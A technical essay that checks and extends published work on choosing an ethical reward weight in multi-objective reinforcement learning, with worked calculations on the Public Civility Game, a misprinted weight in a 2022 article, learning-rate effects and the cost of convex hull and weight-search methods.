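The papers differ on which states to check. In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require the ethical-optimal policy to score highest from every state, and they count n·|S| inequalities for n hull policies and |S| states. In the workshop paper, their formula also covers every state, but they count only one inequality for each initial state. In the 2023 paper, they take the largest fraction over all states when they prove that weights exist, but impose constraints only for initial states when they compute them.

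Checking the initial states is enough for an agent that starts in one of them and follows an optimal policy. The guarantee extends to every state the agent can reach this way, because misbehaviour in any of them would lower the ethical value at the start. It doesn't cover states the agent reaches only by accident, such as through a random exploratory move or someone moving the robot.

For example, the two-state model could have an extra state s2 that the agent never reaches from s0 under an optimal policy. In s2, the agent can end the episode with a harmful act worth (5, −1) or a harmless one worth (0, 0). The threshold is still 1 at s0, but it is 5 at s2. With a weight of 1.01, the agent behaves ethically from s0. In s2, however, the harmful act scores 3.99 and the harmless one 0, so the agent would choose the harmful act. A weight above 5 is enough for both states.

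Checking every state therefore gives the stronger guarantee that the agent's best policy from any state is ethical-optimal. But the weight may be much larger, and a state the agent hardly ever visits may determine it.

The condition for all states also needs a small correction. Once the rubbish is in the bin, a policy that would have thrown it at the neighbour may prescribe the same walk to work as a policy that would have binned it. Their value vectors from that state are identical, so no weight can make one weighted sum strictly greater than the other. The inequalities in the conference paper compare policies in every state, so they have no solution in such a model. The 2023 formula has a zero denominator in the same case. The designer can avoid this by comparing only distinct vectors within each state's hull, which convex hull value iteration already computes. A state with a single vector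 then adds no condition.

### Rare violations and large weights

The formula uses expected values, so a severe violation that seldom happens lowers ethical value only slightly. Suppose a shortcut gains the agent 1 of individual value over a risk-free policy but has probability p of incurring a penalty of 10. The shortcut loses 10p of ethical value on average, so the threshold is 1/(10p).

| Probability of the penalty | Average ethical loss | Threshold |
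|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 100 |

The threshold rises a hundredfold across the rows, even though the gain and the penalty stay the same. An ethical policy has to reach the best attainable normative value, so it cannot take even a one-in-a-thousand risk if a safe alternative exists, and the weight has to be high enough to make that risk unattractive. The same weight applies everywhere in the environment. At a weight of 100, each penalty of 10 takes 1,000 off the agent's combined reward, even for violations that a far smaller weight would have prevented.

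Delay has a similar effect, because the discount factor shrinks a later penalty. If the agent gains 1 and immediately suffers a guaranteed penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.1. If the penalty comes 50 steps later and γ is 0.9, its discounted size is about 0.05 and the threshold is about 19.

A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold in the last row from 100 to 1, but the penalty multiplied by the weight is 1,000 in both cases. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, proves a related result for an agent that receives a fixed penalty whenever a theorem prover finds that an action breaks a norm. Changing the size of the penalty multiplies every policy's ethical value by the same positive number, so the same policies remain ethical. Neufeld concludes that the size is irrelevant and sets the penalty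 to −1, but the weight needed to make the ethical policies optimal still depends on the penalty's size.

Neufeld's penalties apply to an action in a given state, whatever happens next. If the designer of the shortcut example likewise imposed the penalty of 10 for taking the shortcut itself, the threshold would be 0.1 however rare the accident. That would be a different norm, against taking the risk rather than causing the harm.

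Large thresholds are also harder to compute accurately. In the last row of the table, the ethical difference is only 0.01, so if each value could be off by 0.001, the computed threshold could lie anywhere between about 83 and 125. The theorems describe optimal policies and do not guarantee that an agent learning from experience has seen enough to find one. At p = 0.001, an agent that takes the shortcut a thousand times has a 37% chance of never receiving the penalty. Until it receives the penalty, the shortcut will look better to it at any weight.

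### When no policy is ethical

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume throughout that some policy is best on both the normative and the evaluative parts of the ethical reward. In an invented example where this assumption fails, an agent can either do nothing or break a norm to rescue people, doing somewhat worse at its own task as a result.

| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | V_0 + w·(V_N + V_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
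| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Break the norm and rescue | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2w |

Doing nothing has the best normative value and the rescue has the best evaluative value, so neither policy is ethical by the definition. The procedure still gives a threshold of (4 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 2, because the rescue has the higher total ethical value. At any weight above 2, the agent chooses the rescue and breaks the norm. If the designer adds the two ethical rewards before computing the hull, as in the workshop paper, the hull contains only the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), which don't show that the policy with the higher ethical total violates the norm.

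Such a case is possible even though Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2022 article requires every prohibited action to have a negative evaluation. That rule prevents a single action from both breaking a norm and earning praise, but a policy consists of many actions. The agent could trespass, for a penalty of 1, and then pull three people out of the water, for a reward of 1 each. Ignoring discounting, that gives exactly the values in the table.

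The paper justifies its assumption that an ethical policy exists with the maxim "ought implies can", which is a good reason not to blame the agent for failing to do the impossible. But in the rescue example the agent can either obey the norm or save the people, just not both, and the maxim doesn't help decide which it should do. The philosophical distinction behind the two rewards is more helpful. If praiseworthy acts go beyond duty, then the norm is binding and the rescue is optional, so the agent should obey the norm, but the shared weight leads to the opposite result.

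Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also set aside moral dilemmas in which norms contradict each other. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This exclusion doesn't cover the rescue either, because the rescue involves only one norm and the agent can obey it.

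The assumption is also stricter in the 2022 article, where an ethical policy must have a normative value of exactly 0, meaning that it never breaks a norm. In the 2021 papers it only needs the best attainable normative value, so an agent that cannot avoid one minor violation may still have an ethical policy.

A designer can test the 2021 version of the assumption with three runs of ordinary value iteration, which find the highest V_N, the highest V_E and the highest sum V_N + V_E. If some policy is best on both parts, the highest sum equals the other two added together. In the rescue example, the separate maxima are 0 and 3, but the highest sum is 2, so no ethical policy exists. In the rubbish table, the maxima are 0 and 2 and the highest sum is 2, so the assumption holds.

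When the test fails, the designer can give the two parts different weights. In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set these weights equal "without loss of generality". This is correct only because they assume an ethical policy exists. With separate weights, the rescue scores 3w_E − w_N and doing nothing scores 4. If w_N is more than three times w_E, the agent obeys the norm however large the weights are.

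Separate weights also allow a definition of ethical behaviour that some policy always satisfies. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank the objectives and call a policy ethical if it does best on the first, then best on the second among the policies that tie on the first, and so on. In a finite model such a policy always exists, and they prove that suitable positive weights do too. Their proof builds up the weights from the bottom of the ranking. With norms first, praise second and the individual task third, the rescue example works out like this:

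1. Ignore the norm and find a weight on praise that makes the rescue better than doing nothing. The condition is 3w_E > 4, so w_E = 2 is enough.
2. Combine the individual and evaluative rewards at that weight. The rescue now scores 6 and doing nothing scores 4.
3. Find a normative weight that reverses this order. The condition is 6 − w_N < 4, so w_N = 3 is enough.

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, doing nothing scores 4 and the rescue scores 3, so the agent obeys the norm and leaves the people in the water. Someone who thinks it should save them would have to rank praise above norms, and the mathematics works equally well for that ranking. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues likewise report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* that the ethical behaviour of a simulated car depends on the order of its values.

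Neufeld avoids the clash by using a single ethical reward made up only of penalties. With one such reward and a discount factor below 1, a finite model always has a policy with the highest ethical value. An ethical policy in this sense therefore always exists, although it may still break norms. Neufeld resolves conflicts between norms before applying any penalty. In one example, a driver must not speed but ought to when taking a dying child to hospital. The second norm takes priority, so the driver receives no penalty for speeding and the weight isn't needed to resolve the conflict.

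The method does less well with duties that arise only after another norm has been broken. Suppose an agent ought to do a, and if it fails to do a, it ought at least to do b rather than c. In Neufeld's framework, b and c receive the same penalty because the duty to do a rules out both. An agent that has to choose between b and c will then choose based on its individual reward, however large the ethical weight is.

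## An exact calculation and a learning run in the Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test the procedure on the Public Civility Game, in which rubbish lies on a path, in both of their 2021 papers and again in 2022. The game is small enough that a reader can check the published weight with a pocket calculator, and the same arithmetic shows which of the designer's choices the weight depends on.

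### The grid and the rewards

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) introduced the game in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*. In this version both agents learn, and the rubbish starts in any of six cells besides the two where the agents stand. These eight cells are consistent with two parallel lanes of four, so the walk to work takes three moves. Bins stand at the side. In later versions only the left agent learns, and the rubbish always starts directly in front of it.

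The agent has six actions. It can move forward, left or right, or push forward, left or right. A push leaves the agent in place and shifts the rubbish if it lies in front of the agent. No action is labelled "wait", so an agent that wants to let its neighbour pass must use its step another way, such as by pushing the rubbish one cell further along.

The individual reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. In the 2021 papers, the normative reward is −10 for a push that lands the rubbish on the neighbour, and the evaluative reward is 10 for a push that puts it in a bin. The discount factor is 0.7.

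These numbers come from the 2020 game, where 20 was also the maximum number of steps in an episode. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose the two tens by hand to satisfy an inequality. Without ethical rewards, an ethical agent next to an unethical one could expect a value of 4.37, while an unethical agent next to an ethical one could expect 6.38. The inequality required the ethical rewards to more than make up this difference. The researchers note that infinitely many other settings would also have done so.

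### Three published hulls

Each of the three later papers gives a partial hull with three policies, which the authors call unethical, regimented and ethical. The unethical policy throws the rubbish aside at once, the regimented policy obeys the norm against hitting the neighbour, and the ethical policy takes the rubbish to the bin.

In the table below, each pair is (V_0, V_e) from the starting state, followed by the ethical weights for which the policy is best.

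| Policy | Conference paper, 2021 | Workshop paper, 2021 | Journal article, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | (4.67, −10), up to 0.24 | (4.67, −5), up to 0.52 | (4.67, −0.5), up to 5.2 |
| Regimented | (2.27, 0), 0.24 to 0.7 | (1.43, 1.2), 0.52 to 0.7 | (1.43, 0.12), 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | (0.59, 2.4), from 0.7 | (0.59, 2.4), from 0.7 | (0.59, 0.24), from 7 |

The regimented policy has the second-best vector in every column, so comparing it with the ethical policy gives the threshold. For the conference paper, the threshold is (2.27 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 0) = 0.7. For the other two columns, it is 0.84/1.2 = 0.7 and 0.84/0.12 = 7.

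### Rebuilding the values by hand

None of the papers derives the values in the hulls step by step, but they follow from the rewards. Suppose the agent spends n steps on the way and reaches its goal on the step after that. It collects −1 on each of the first n steps and then 20, so its individual value is:

V_0 = 20·γⁿ − (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 20·γⁿ − (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

| n | Discounted goal reward | Discounted step penalties | V_0 |
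|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.86 | 2.19 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 2.53 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The last column matches the three individual values in the conference paper to two decimal places, which also confirms that the agent receives the 20 only once and that the episode then ends.

In their 2020 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count three moves for the walk and one more step for each push, so a trip with a single push to the side takes four steps. The first three steps each give a reward of −1 and the fourth gives 20, so n is 3.

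The ethical policy takes six steps, which leaves room for three pushes. One sequence that fits is to push the rubbish forward, move up, push it forward again, move up, push it sideways into a bin and walk into the goal. The push into the bin is then the fifth step, and its reward of 10 shrinks by the discount factor four times:

10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.40

That is the published ethical value. The −10 arises because the unethical policy hits the neighbour on the first step, before any discounting.

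With γ = 0.7, a reward of 20 on the sixth step is worth only 3.36 at the start, and the step penalties cancel most of that. The agent that takes the rubbish to the bin still arrives at work, but its individual return for the trip is only slightly above zero.

### A neighbour who may hesitate

In the workshop paper, the right agent stands still on its first turn half the time. An immediate throw therefore hits it in only half the runs, and the average penalty falls from 10 to 5. The ethical policy's values do not change. The regimented policy's values change from (2.27, 0) to (1.43, 1.2), which seems odd at first because a policy that only obeys the norm now earns praise.

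The new vector is the average of two vectors in the conference paper, those of the regimented policy and the ethical policy:

(2.27 + 0.59)/2 = 1.43 and (0 + 2.4)/2 = 1.2

So the numbers fit a policy that throws the rubbish aside in half the runs and takes it to the bin in the other half, depending on what the neighbour does. The paper doesn't list the policy's moves, but the following plan produces exactly these values.

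The agent begins by pushing the rubbish forward one cell, and sees whether the neighbour has set off. If it has, it will be out of the way by the time the agent has moved up and can push the rubbish sideways, and the whole trip takes five steps. If the neighbour hesitated, the same sideways push would hit it. The agent could push the rubbish sideways one step later, for a trip of six steps. But the trip to the bin also takes six steps, so in this case earning the praise takes no extra time, and any positive ethical weight makes the bin the better choice.

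The threshold is still 0.7 because the individual value the agent gives up and the ethical value it gains both halve, which leaves their ratio unchanged. When the neighbour hesitates, the regimented and ethical policies both use the bin, so they differ only in the other half of the runs. The individual value given up therefore falls from 1.68 to 0.84, and the ethical value gained falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

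The hesitation makes it harder to keep the agent from throwing the rubbish at its neighbour. At a weight of 0.4, the agent in the conference paper obeys the norm, because the immediate throw scores 4.67 − 4 = 0.67 and the regimented policy scores 2.27. In the workshop paper, the immediate throw scores 4.67 − 2 = 2.67 at the same weight, which is more than the regimented policy's 1.91.

### What the weight depends on

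The regimented and ethical policies in the conference paper differ by a single step. By going to the bin, the agent takes one more penalty of 1 and receives its 20 one step later, which loses it 20(1 − γ). In exchange it gets 10 for the bin. All three amounts shrink by the same factor of γ⁴, because they all come after four earlier steps, so the factor cancels:

w\* = (20(1 − γ) + 1)/10

At γ = 0.7, the numerator is 6 + 1 = 7 and the threshold is exactly 0.7. The formula is calculated from the published rewards. It also gives the threshold for untested rewards, as long as the same three policies stay on the hull.

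| Change to the conference version | w\* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Goal reward 40 | 1.3 |
| Step penalty 2 | 0.8 |
| Bin reward 1 | 7 |
| Penalty for hitting the neighbour 20 | 0.7 |

In the last row, doubling the penalty for hitting the neighbour leaves the threshold unchanged, because the second-best policy never hits anyone. The ethical weight has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of saving a step by not using the bin. An agent that only had to refrain from hitting its neighbour would need a weight above 0.24. Requiring it to also earn all the available praise makes the necessary weight almost three times as large.

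The penalty matters only below about 3.43, where the regimented policy drops off the hull and the agent switches directly from throwing the rubbish at the neighbour to using the bin. With no penalty, the threshold would be (4.67 − 0.59)/2.4 = 1.7. In the workshop version, where half the immediate throws miss, the penalty has to be twice as large, about 6.86, to keep the regimented policy on the hull.

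Discounting strongly affects the ethical weight needed because it determines how much the agent loses by arriving one step later. An impatient agent loses a lot, so it needs a larger weight to go to the bin. At γ = 0.9, the individual values in the conference version become 11.87, 9.68 and 7.71, the ethical policy's ethical value becomes 6.56, and the threshold is (9.68 − 7.71)/6.56 = 0.3.

The same change to the workshop version goes wrong if one simply uses the formula. At γ = 0.9 its three vectors are (11.87, −5), (8.70, 3.28) and (7.71, 6.56). The regimented policy would overtake the unethical one at a weight of 0.38, but by then the ethical policy has already overtaken the regimented one, at 0.3. No weight makes the regimented policy best, so it isn't on the hull. The comparison that counts is between the unethical and ethical policies:

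w\* = (11.87 − 7.71)/(6.56 + 5) = 0.36

A designer who relied on the formula and set the weight to 0.31 would get an agent that throws the rubbish at its neighbour, because that policy scores 10.32 and using the bin scores 9.75. The regimented policy leaves the hull once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.79, where γ³ passes one half. A change in discounting can therefore alter which policy is second-best, even in a game with only three policies of interest, and the designer has to compute the hull again.

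For the same reason, the calculation has to use the learner's discount factor. Suppose a designer computes the weight for the workshop version at γ = 0.9, adds a margin of 0.01 to get 0.37, and then trains an agent at γ = 0.7. The unethical policy scores 4.67 − 0.37 × 5 = 2.82, above the regimented policy at 1.87 and the ethical one at 1.48. Computing the weight at γ = 0.7 and training at γ = 0.9 would be harmless, because a weight of 0.71 is more than enough at γ = 0.9.

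### A misprinted weight

In their 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues derive the ethical rewards from a formal definition of a moral value, which rates each action between −1 and 1. The reward is −1 for hitting the neighbour and 1 for using the bin. All the ethical values are a tenth of those in the workshop paper, so the threshold is 7 and the weight, which includes a margin, is 7.1.

When they turn to the learning run, however, they print the combined reward as R_0 + 0.71(R_N + R_E). The difference is not trivial, as the weighted sums for the article's own hull show:

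| Policy | Weight 0.71 | Weight 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.32 | 1.12 |
| Regimented | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| Ethical | 0.76 | 2.29 |

At 0.71 the unethical policy is best by a wide margin and the ethical policy is worst, so an agent that learned to maximise this reward would throw the rubbish at its neighbour.

The learning run reported in the 2022 article is most likely the one from the 2021 workshop paper, and its description was copied without the change of scale. The article gives the agent's final values as 0.59 and 2.4, "precisely the value of the Ethical policy", but the ethical policy in that article has an ethical value of 0.24. The figure of 2.4 belongs to the older rewards of ±10, for which the right weight is 0.71, and the learning settings and episode counts also match those in the workshop paper. The theorem and the weight of 7.1 are unaffected, but anyone who reimplements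 the 2022 example from the printed reward will get the wrong behaviour, and the article probably doesn't contain a second, independent run.

### The learning run

The workshop paper gives the fullest account of the run. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the ethical weight to 0.71 and let the left agent learn by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.7. The learning rate is the share of each old estimate that a new experience replaces. The agent chose its actions by the ε-greedy rule, under which it usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. (This ε is a probability of exploring and has nothing to do with the margin added to the threshold.)

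After 5,000 iterations, the agent had learned to take the rubbish to the bin on its way to work, a result the authors considered inevitable. Its individual and ethical values settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The agent had very little to gain by preferring the bin to the regimented policy. At a weight of 0.71, the scores in the workshop version are:

- Ethical: 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.294
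- Regimented: 1.43 + 0.71 × 1.2 = 2.282
- Unethical: 4.67 − 0.71 × 5 = 1.12

The margin of 0.012 is about half a per cent of the score, or roughly an eightieth of the penalty for a single step. In the conference version it is 0.024, because there the two policies differ in every run. The ethical and regimented policies would be hard to distinguish on a graph of the combined reward. But the published graph shows the two values separately, and an individual value of 0.59 is easy to distinguish from 1.43, so the graph identifies the policy that the agent learned.

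An agent can detect a margin as small as 0.012 in this game because the only chance event is whether the neighbour hesitates on its first turn. After that, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once the estimates for the following step are right, each update at a learning rate of 0.8 removes 80% of the remaining error, so four updates leave 0.16% of it. In a noisier environment, estimates that follow the latest experience so closely would swing by far more than 0.012, and the agent would need a lower learning rate or a larger weight.

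The immediate throw is the one place where the noise gets in. With the weight at 0.71, a throw that hits the neighbour is worth 4.67 − 7.1 = −2.43 in total, and one that misses is worth 4.67. The average of 1.12 is well below the bin's 2.29. But a learning rate of 0.8 gives the agent hardly any memory of the average. Even if its estimate for throwing stands at −2.43, one lucky miss raises it to:

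0.8 × 4.67 + 0.2 × (−2.43) = 3.25

Throwing now looks better to the agent than using the bin, so it keeps throwing, apart from random exploration, until it hits the neighbour. A hit lowers the estimate for throwing to −1.01 or less, and the agent returns to the bin. At a learning rate of 0.1, by contrast, an estimate that started at the true average would exceed the bin's only after four misses in a row.

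This calculation from the published values doesn't contradict the reported result, since the agent always returns to the ethical policy after the next hit. If it stopped exploring in time, its values would settle as reported. The published account doesn't include the exploration rate or whether it fell during training. But the calculation does count against the 2022 article's remark that the learning rate is not significant in deterministic environments such as this one. The neighbour's first move makes the game non-deterministic, and the usual convergence proof for Q-learning then requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. The ethical policy is optimal at either learning rate, but the rate affects how often the agent hits its neighbour before it settles down. The published account doesn't include a count of these hits.

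The run is only an illustration of the procedure. It shows that a standard learner found the ethical policy at the computed weight at least once. The paper mentions no repetitions with other random seeds, so we can't tell how often learning would fail. The run also doesn't test the threshold, since an agent that learned the ethical policy at 0.71 might also have learned it at 0.5. A second run at 0.69 would have tested the threshold better. At that weight the regimented policy scores 2.258 and the ethical one 2.246, so a good learner should use the bin in only half the runs.

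Unlike this run, the 2020 experiments were repeated. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained both agents by Q-learning for 3,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.5, and tested them for 1,000. They did this 300 times for each of three sets of rewards.

| Rewards | Average steps per trip | Episodes in which an agent got hurt | Episodes that ended with the rubbish in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
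| Task and norm | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Task, norm and praise | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The norm alone ended the violence, and adding praise brought all the rubbish to the bins in almost the same time. Since the authors added the rewards together without weighting them, the last row corresponds to an ethical weight of 1. The threshold of 0.7 doesn't carry over directly to a game with two learners and randomly placed rubbish. But in the workshop version, a weight of 1 would give the ethical policy a score of 2.99 and the regimented policy 2.63. That margin of 0.36 is thirty times the margin at 0.71, so the learners in the repeated experiments probably had a much easier task than they would have had at the minimal weight.

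## Computational cost and cheaper routes to the same weight

Computing the hull takes little time in a game as small as the Public Civility Game, but this first step takes most of the time in larger models. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state in both 2021 papers that CHVI needs O(n log n) times as much computation as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull. O notation describes how fast the computation grows, ignoring constant factors. Going from 10 policies to 1,000 multiplies n log n by about 300. Neither paper reports a running time.

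### Where the estimate comes from

The papers cite Barrett and Narayanan for this estimate, but the general bound in that work is much higher. Scaling or translating a hull takes time proportional to n, because the program handles each vector once. Adding two hulls is the slowest operation. The obvious method adds every vector in one hull to every vector in the other, which gives n² sums, and then takes the hull of those sums. With d rewards, this takes time up to order n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. Since the program may have to add hulls at every update, Barrett and Narayanan multiply the total running time of ordinary reinforcement learning by this factor.

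| Number of rewards | Factor | With 10 policies on the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | n² | 100 |
| 4 or 5 | n⁴ | 10,000 |
| 6 or 7 | n⁶ | 1,000,000 |

Barrett and Narayanan expect the extra work to be manageable with five rewards or fewer. That seems optimistic given the middle row, although the bound is an upper limit and real problems may need less computation. The hull never shrinks when the designer adds a reward, because a policy that was best before is still best when the new reward has a weight of zero. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a synthetic environment in their paper on value systems to measure how the computation needed to guarantee ethical learning grows with the number of values.

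With two rewards, the program can add hulls more quickly. Barrett and Narayanan mention that efficient methods exist but don't describe them. One method treats each hull as a series of steps from the vector with the most individual value to the one with the most ethical value. In the earlier example of a random next state, the program added {(3, 0), (2, 1)} to {(1, 0), (0, 2)}. The step in the first hull gives up 1 of individual value for 1 of ethical value, and the step in the second gives up 1 for 2. The program starts at the sum of the two first vectors, (4, 0), and first takes the step that gains more ethical value per unit of individual value given up. This leads to (3, 2), and the other step then leads to (2, 3), which completes the hull. The program never forms the useless vector (3, 1). Adding two hulls of 1,000 vectors each takes about 2,000 steps this way, instead of a million sums.

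The remaining work is mostly sorting, which takes time of order n log n. So the published estimate is reasonable for two rewards, as long as n is the size of the largest hull in any state during the calculation. Barrett and Narayanan warn that the hulls can be larger in the early sweeps than at the end. The estimate also applies to the conference paper's vectors of three numbers, because the two ethical rewards share a weight, but it does not apply to several values with separate weights.

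The program can also save time by reusing work between sweeps. Barrett and Narayanan suggest storing a reason for each decision to keep or discard a vector, such as a weighting for which the vector is best. Because the vectors move only slightly between sweeps, the program can check the stored reasons and rebuild the hull only if one fails. The check takes up to order n² time, so it saves a lot of time with four or more rewards but none with two.

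### How many policies are on the hull

The estimate is of little use without n, which the designer usually learns only by computing the hull. In the worst case, according to Barrett and Narayanan, every deterministic policy is best for some weighting, so n is |A|^|S|, the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With four actions, the ten states of the earlier example give about a million policies, and fifty states give about 10³⁰.

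Restricting the weights to positive values reduces the work of computing the hull only by a constant factor. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that each condition requiring a weight to be positive halves this work on average, so with two rewards, requiring both weights to be positive leaves about a quarter of it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claim only that the partial hull has no more policies than the full one. If every policy on the hull is best for some positive weights, the restriction removes none of them.

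With two rewards, the hull is much smaller than in the worst case if the agent's actions affect its rewards but not where it goes next. Each state then contributes to the total independently, so the hull is a sum of small hulls, one per state. It can be built by sorting the steps between neighbouring vectors in the small hulls by slope. A state with |A| actions supplies at most |A| − 1 steps, so the full hull has at most 1 + |S|·(|A| − 1) vectors. For ten states and four actions, the limit is 31.

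This limit fails once actions affect where the agent goes. In an invented model without discounting, an agent in the first of two states can either move to the second state for no reward, or take (5, 5) and then have only an even chance of reaching the second state. In the second state it chooses between (16, 0) and (0, 16). The four policies have these values:

| First state | Second state | Value vector | Best for weights |
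|---|---|---|---|
| Move on | (16, 0) | (16, 0) | up to 0.6 |
| Take (5, 5) | (16, 0) | (13, 5) | 0.6 to 1 |
| Take (5, 5) | (0, 16) | (5, 13) | 1 to 1.67 |
| Move on | (0, 16) | (0, 16) | from 1.67 |

All four policies are on the hull, although the formula for independent states would allow only three. The worst case can therefore occur with just two rewards, at least in a model this small. Neither Barrett and Narayanan nor the 2021 papers on the ethical weight give a lower bound for two rewards.

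The published examples have small hulls. The civility game has three policies on its partial hull, and Barrett and Narayanan's resource problem, which has three rewards, has six. *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé) uses a problem in which a submarine looks for treasure on a 10 by 11 grid, with one reward for saving time and another for the treasure. This problem has ten best policies, one for each treasure. But researchers choose such examples partly because the results are easy to understand, so they are weak evidence about the size of hulls in models built for other purposes.

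### Searching over weights

The designer needs only one number from the hull, so computing the rest may not be necessary. Van Moffaert and colleagues consider CHVI's operations very computationally intensive and search over the weights instead, solving an ordinary single-reward problem at each weight they try. With two rewards, they put the weights on a scale from 0 to 1 and start at the two ends. They solve the problem again at the midpoint if the ends give policies with different values, and they keep splitting any interval where this happens. If both ends of an interval give the same policy, that policy is best throughout the interval, so they don't split it.

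Splitting intervals uses far fewer solves than trying evenly spaced weights. In the submarine problem, one policy is best for a large part of the scale and the others only for narrow ranges, so evenly spaced weights would mostly find the same policy. But splitting intervals never locates a boundary exactly. In Van Moffaert and colleagues' illustration, the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.375 after four rounds. Further rounds could find another policy in that gap or keep narrowing it forever.

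A simplified search is enough to find the ethical weight. Every weight above the threshold works and no weight below it does, so the designer can keep halving the interval between a weight that fails and one that works. To test a weight, the program solves the weighted problem, and the weight fails if the best score is higher than the ethical-optimal policy's score. In the two-state model, a search that starts with 0 and 3 tries 1.5, which works, then 0.75, which fails, then 1.125, which works. After ten solves the interval is about 0.003 wide. Apart from numerical error in the solves, the upper end of the interval is always a weight that works, so the designer can use it without knowing the exact threshold.

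A better choice of weights makes the search exact. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proposes a different method, but it also describes Optimistic Linear Support, which solves the single-reward problem for the weighting that could improve the current set of policies the most. Optimistic Linear Support can be adapted to find only the ethical weight. The designer takes the ethical-optimal policy and a second policy, and tries the weight at which they tie. If a third policy beats both, it replaces the second, and the designer tries the weight at the new tie. When no policy beats the tied pair, the weight at which they tie is the threshold.

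In the two-state model, the designer who found only policies A and C concluded that a weight of 0.51 was enough. Solving the model again at a weight of 1/2, where A and C tie at 1.5, would have revealed policy B, which scores 2. B and C tie at a weight of 1, where no policy scores higher, so the threshold is 1. In the conference version of the civility game, the unethical and ethical policies tie at a weight of 0.33. The regimented policy scores higher than both there, and its tie with the ethical policy gives the published weight of 0.7.

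Each replacement is on the hull and has more ethical value than the last, so the search needs at most a few more solves than there are hull vectors. It usually skips some of those vectors. With several starting states, the designer can compute the weight at which the values tie for each state and try the largest.

More unknown weights make a search much harder. Van Moffaert and colleagues' splitting rule adds 1 new weighting per split with two rewards, 5 with three and 19 with four. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) reports similar growth on a more general problem, finding Pareto-optimal deterministic policies that no weighted sum would select. For a grid of values with 100 cells along each axis, its bound on the number of single-objective solves is 199 for two objectives, 29,701 for three and about 3.9 million for four. The ethical embedding problem avoids this growth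 as long as all the ethical rewards share one weight.

### Neighbouring policies

Li and colleagues' own algorithm moves along the edge of the set of attainable values. They prove that the corners of this set correspond to deterministic policies, and that policies at neighbouring corners of the Pareto front almost always differ in only one state. In the two-state model, A and B differ only in the action at s0, and B and C only in the action at s1.

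The algorithm solves a single-reward problem once, with any positive weights, to find a first corner. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state. With ten states and four actions, that means 30 policies out of about a million. It discards those that another policy beats on every objective, computes the hull of the rest together with the current policy, and keeps the edges and faces that belong to the Pareto front. It then explores the policies at the other corners of those edges and faces. It takes one round per corner, so a large front still takes a long time, but no update has to handle sets of vectors.

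The "almost always" in Li and colleagues' theorem excludes models whose numbers happen to coincide. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated decisions and chooses a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1) each time. Without discounting, the possible totals are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which lie on a straight line. Only the two ends are corners, and their policies differ in both decisions. The theorem allows such exceptions because a small random change to the rewards removes them. But gridworld designers like round numbers and symmetrical layouts, so coincidences are common in gridworlds.

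To compute the ethical weight, the designer needs only the edge of the front between the ethical-optimal vector and the second-best. If the policies at the two ends of that edge differ in one state, the second-best policy is one of the few that can be made by changing a single action of the ethical-optimal policy.

### One action at a time

Bellman's optimality condition expresses this observation as a formula, without the exception for coincidences. Roijers and colleagues explain in their survey that the optimal value of each state equals the value of the best action there. A policy is therefore optimal from every state if and only if it can't be improved by changing a single action and then returning to the policy.

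This test also catches misbehaviour that benefits the agent only after several steps. Any finite plan of this kind has a last deviation, after which the agent follows the policy again. If no single deviation benefits the agent, it loses nothing by dropping the last one, then the one before it, until none is left. With discounting, the same argument works for plans that never end.

Let V_0\*(s) and V_e\*(s) be the values of the ethical-optimal policy from state s. Let Q_0\*(s, a) and Q_e\*(s, a) be the values of taking action a once in s and following the ethical-optimal policy from then on. At an ethical weight of w, the policy is optimal from every state if, for every s and a:

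Q_0\*(s, a) + w·Q_e\*(s, a) ≤ V_0\*(s) + w·V_e\*(s)

No action can gain ethical value, since the policy already has the highest ethical value from every state. If an action keeps the ethical value the same, it cannot gain individual value either, because the ethical-optimal policy has the highest V_0 among the ethical policies. Such an action satisfies the condition at any weight. Only the actions that lose ethical value put a limit on w, and for these the condition rearranges to:

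w ≥ (Q_0\*(s, a) − V_0\*(s)) / (V_e\*(s) − Q_e\*(s, a))

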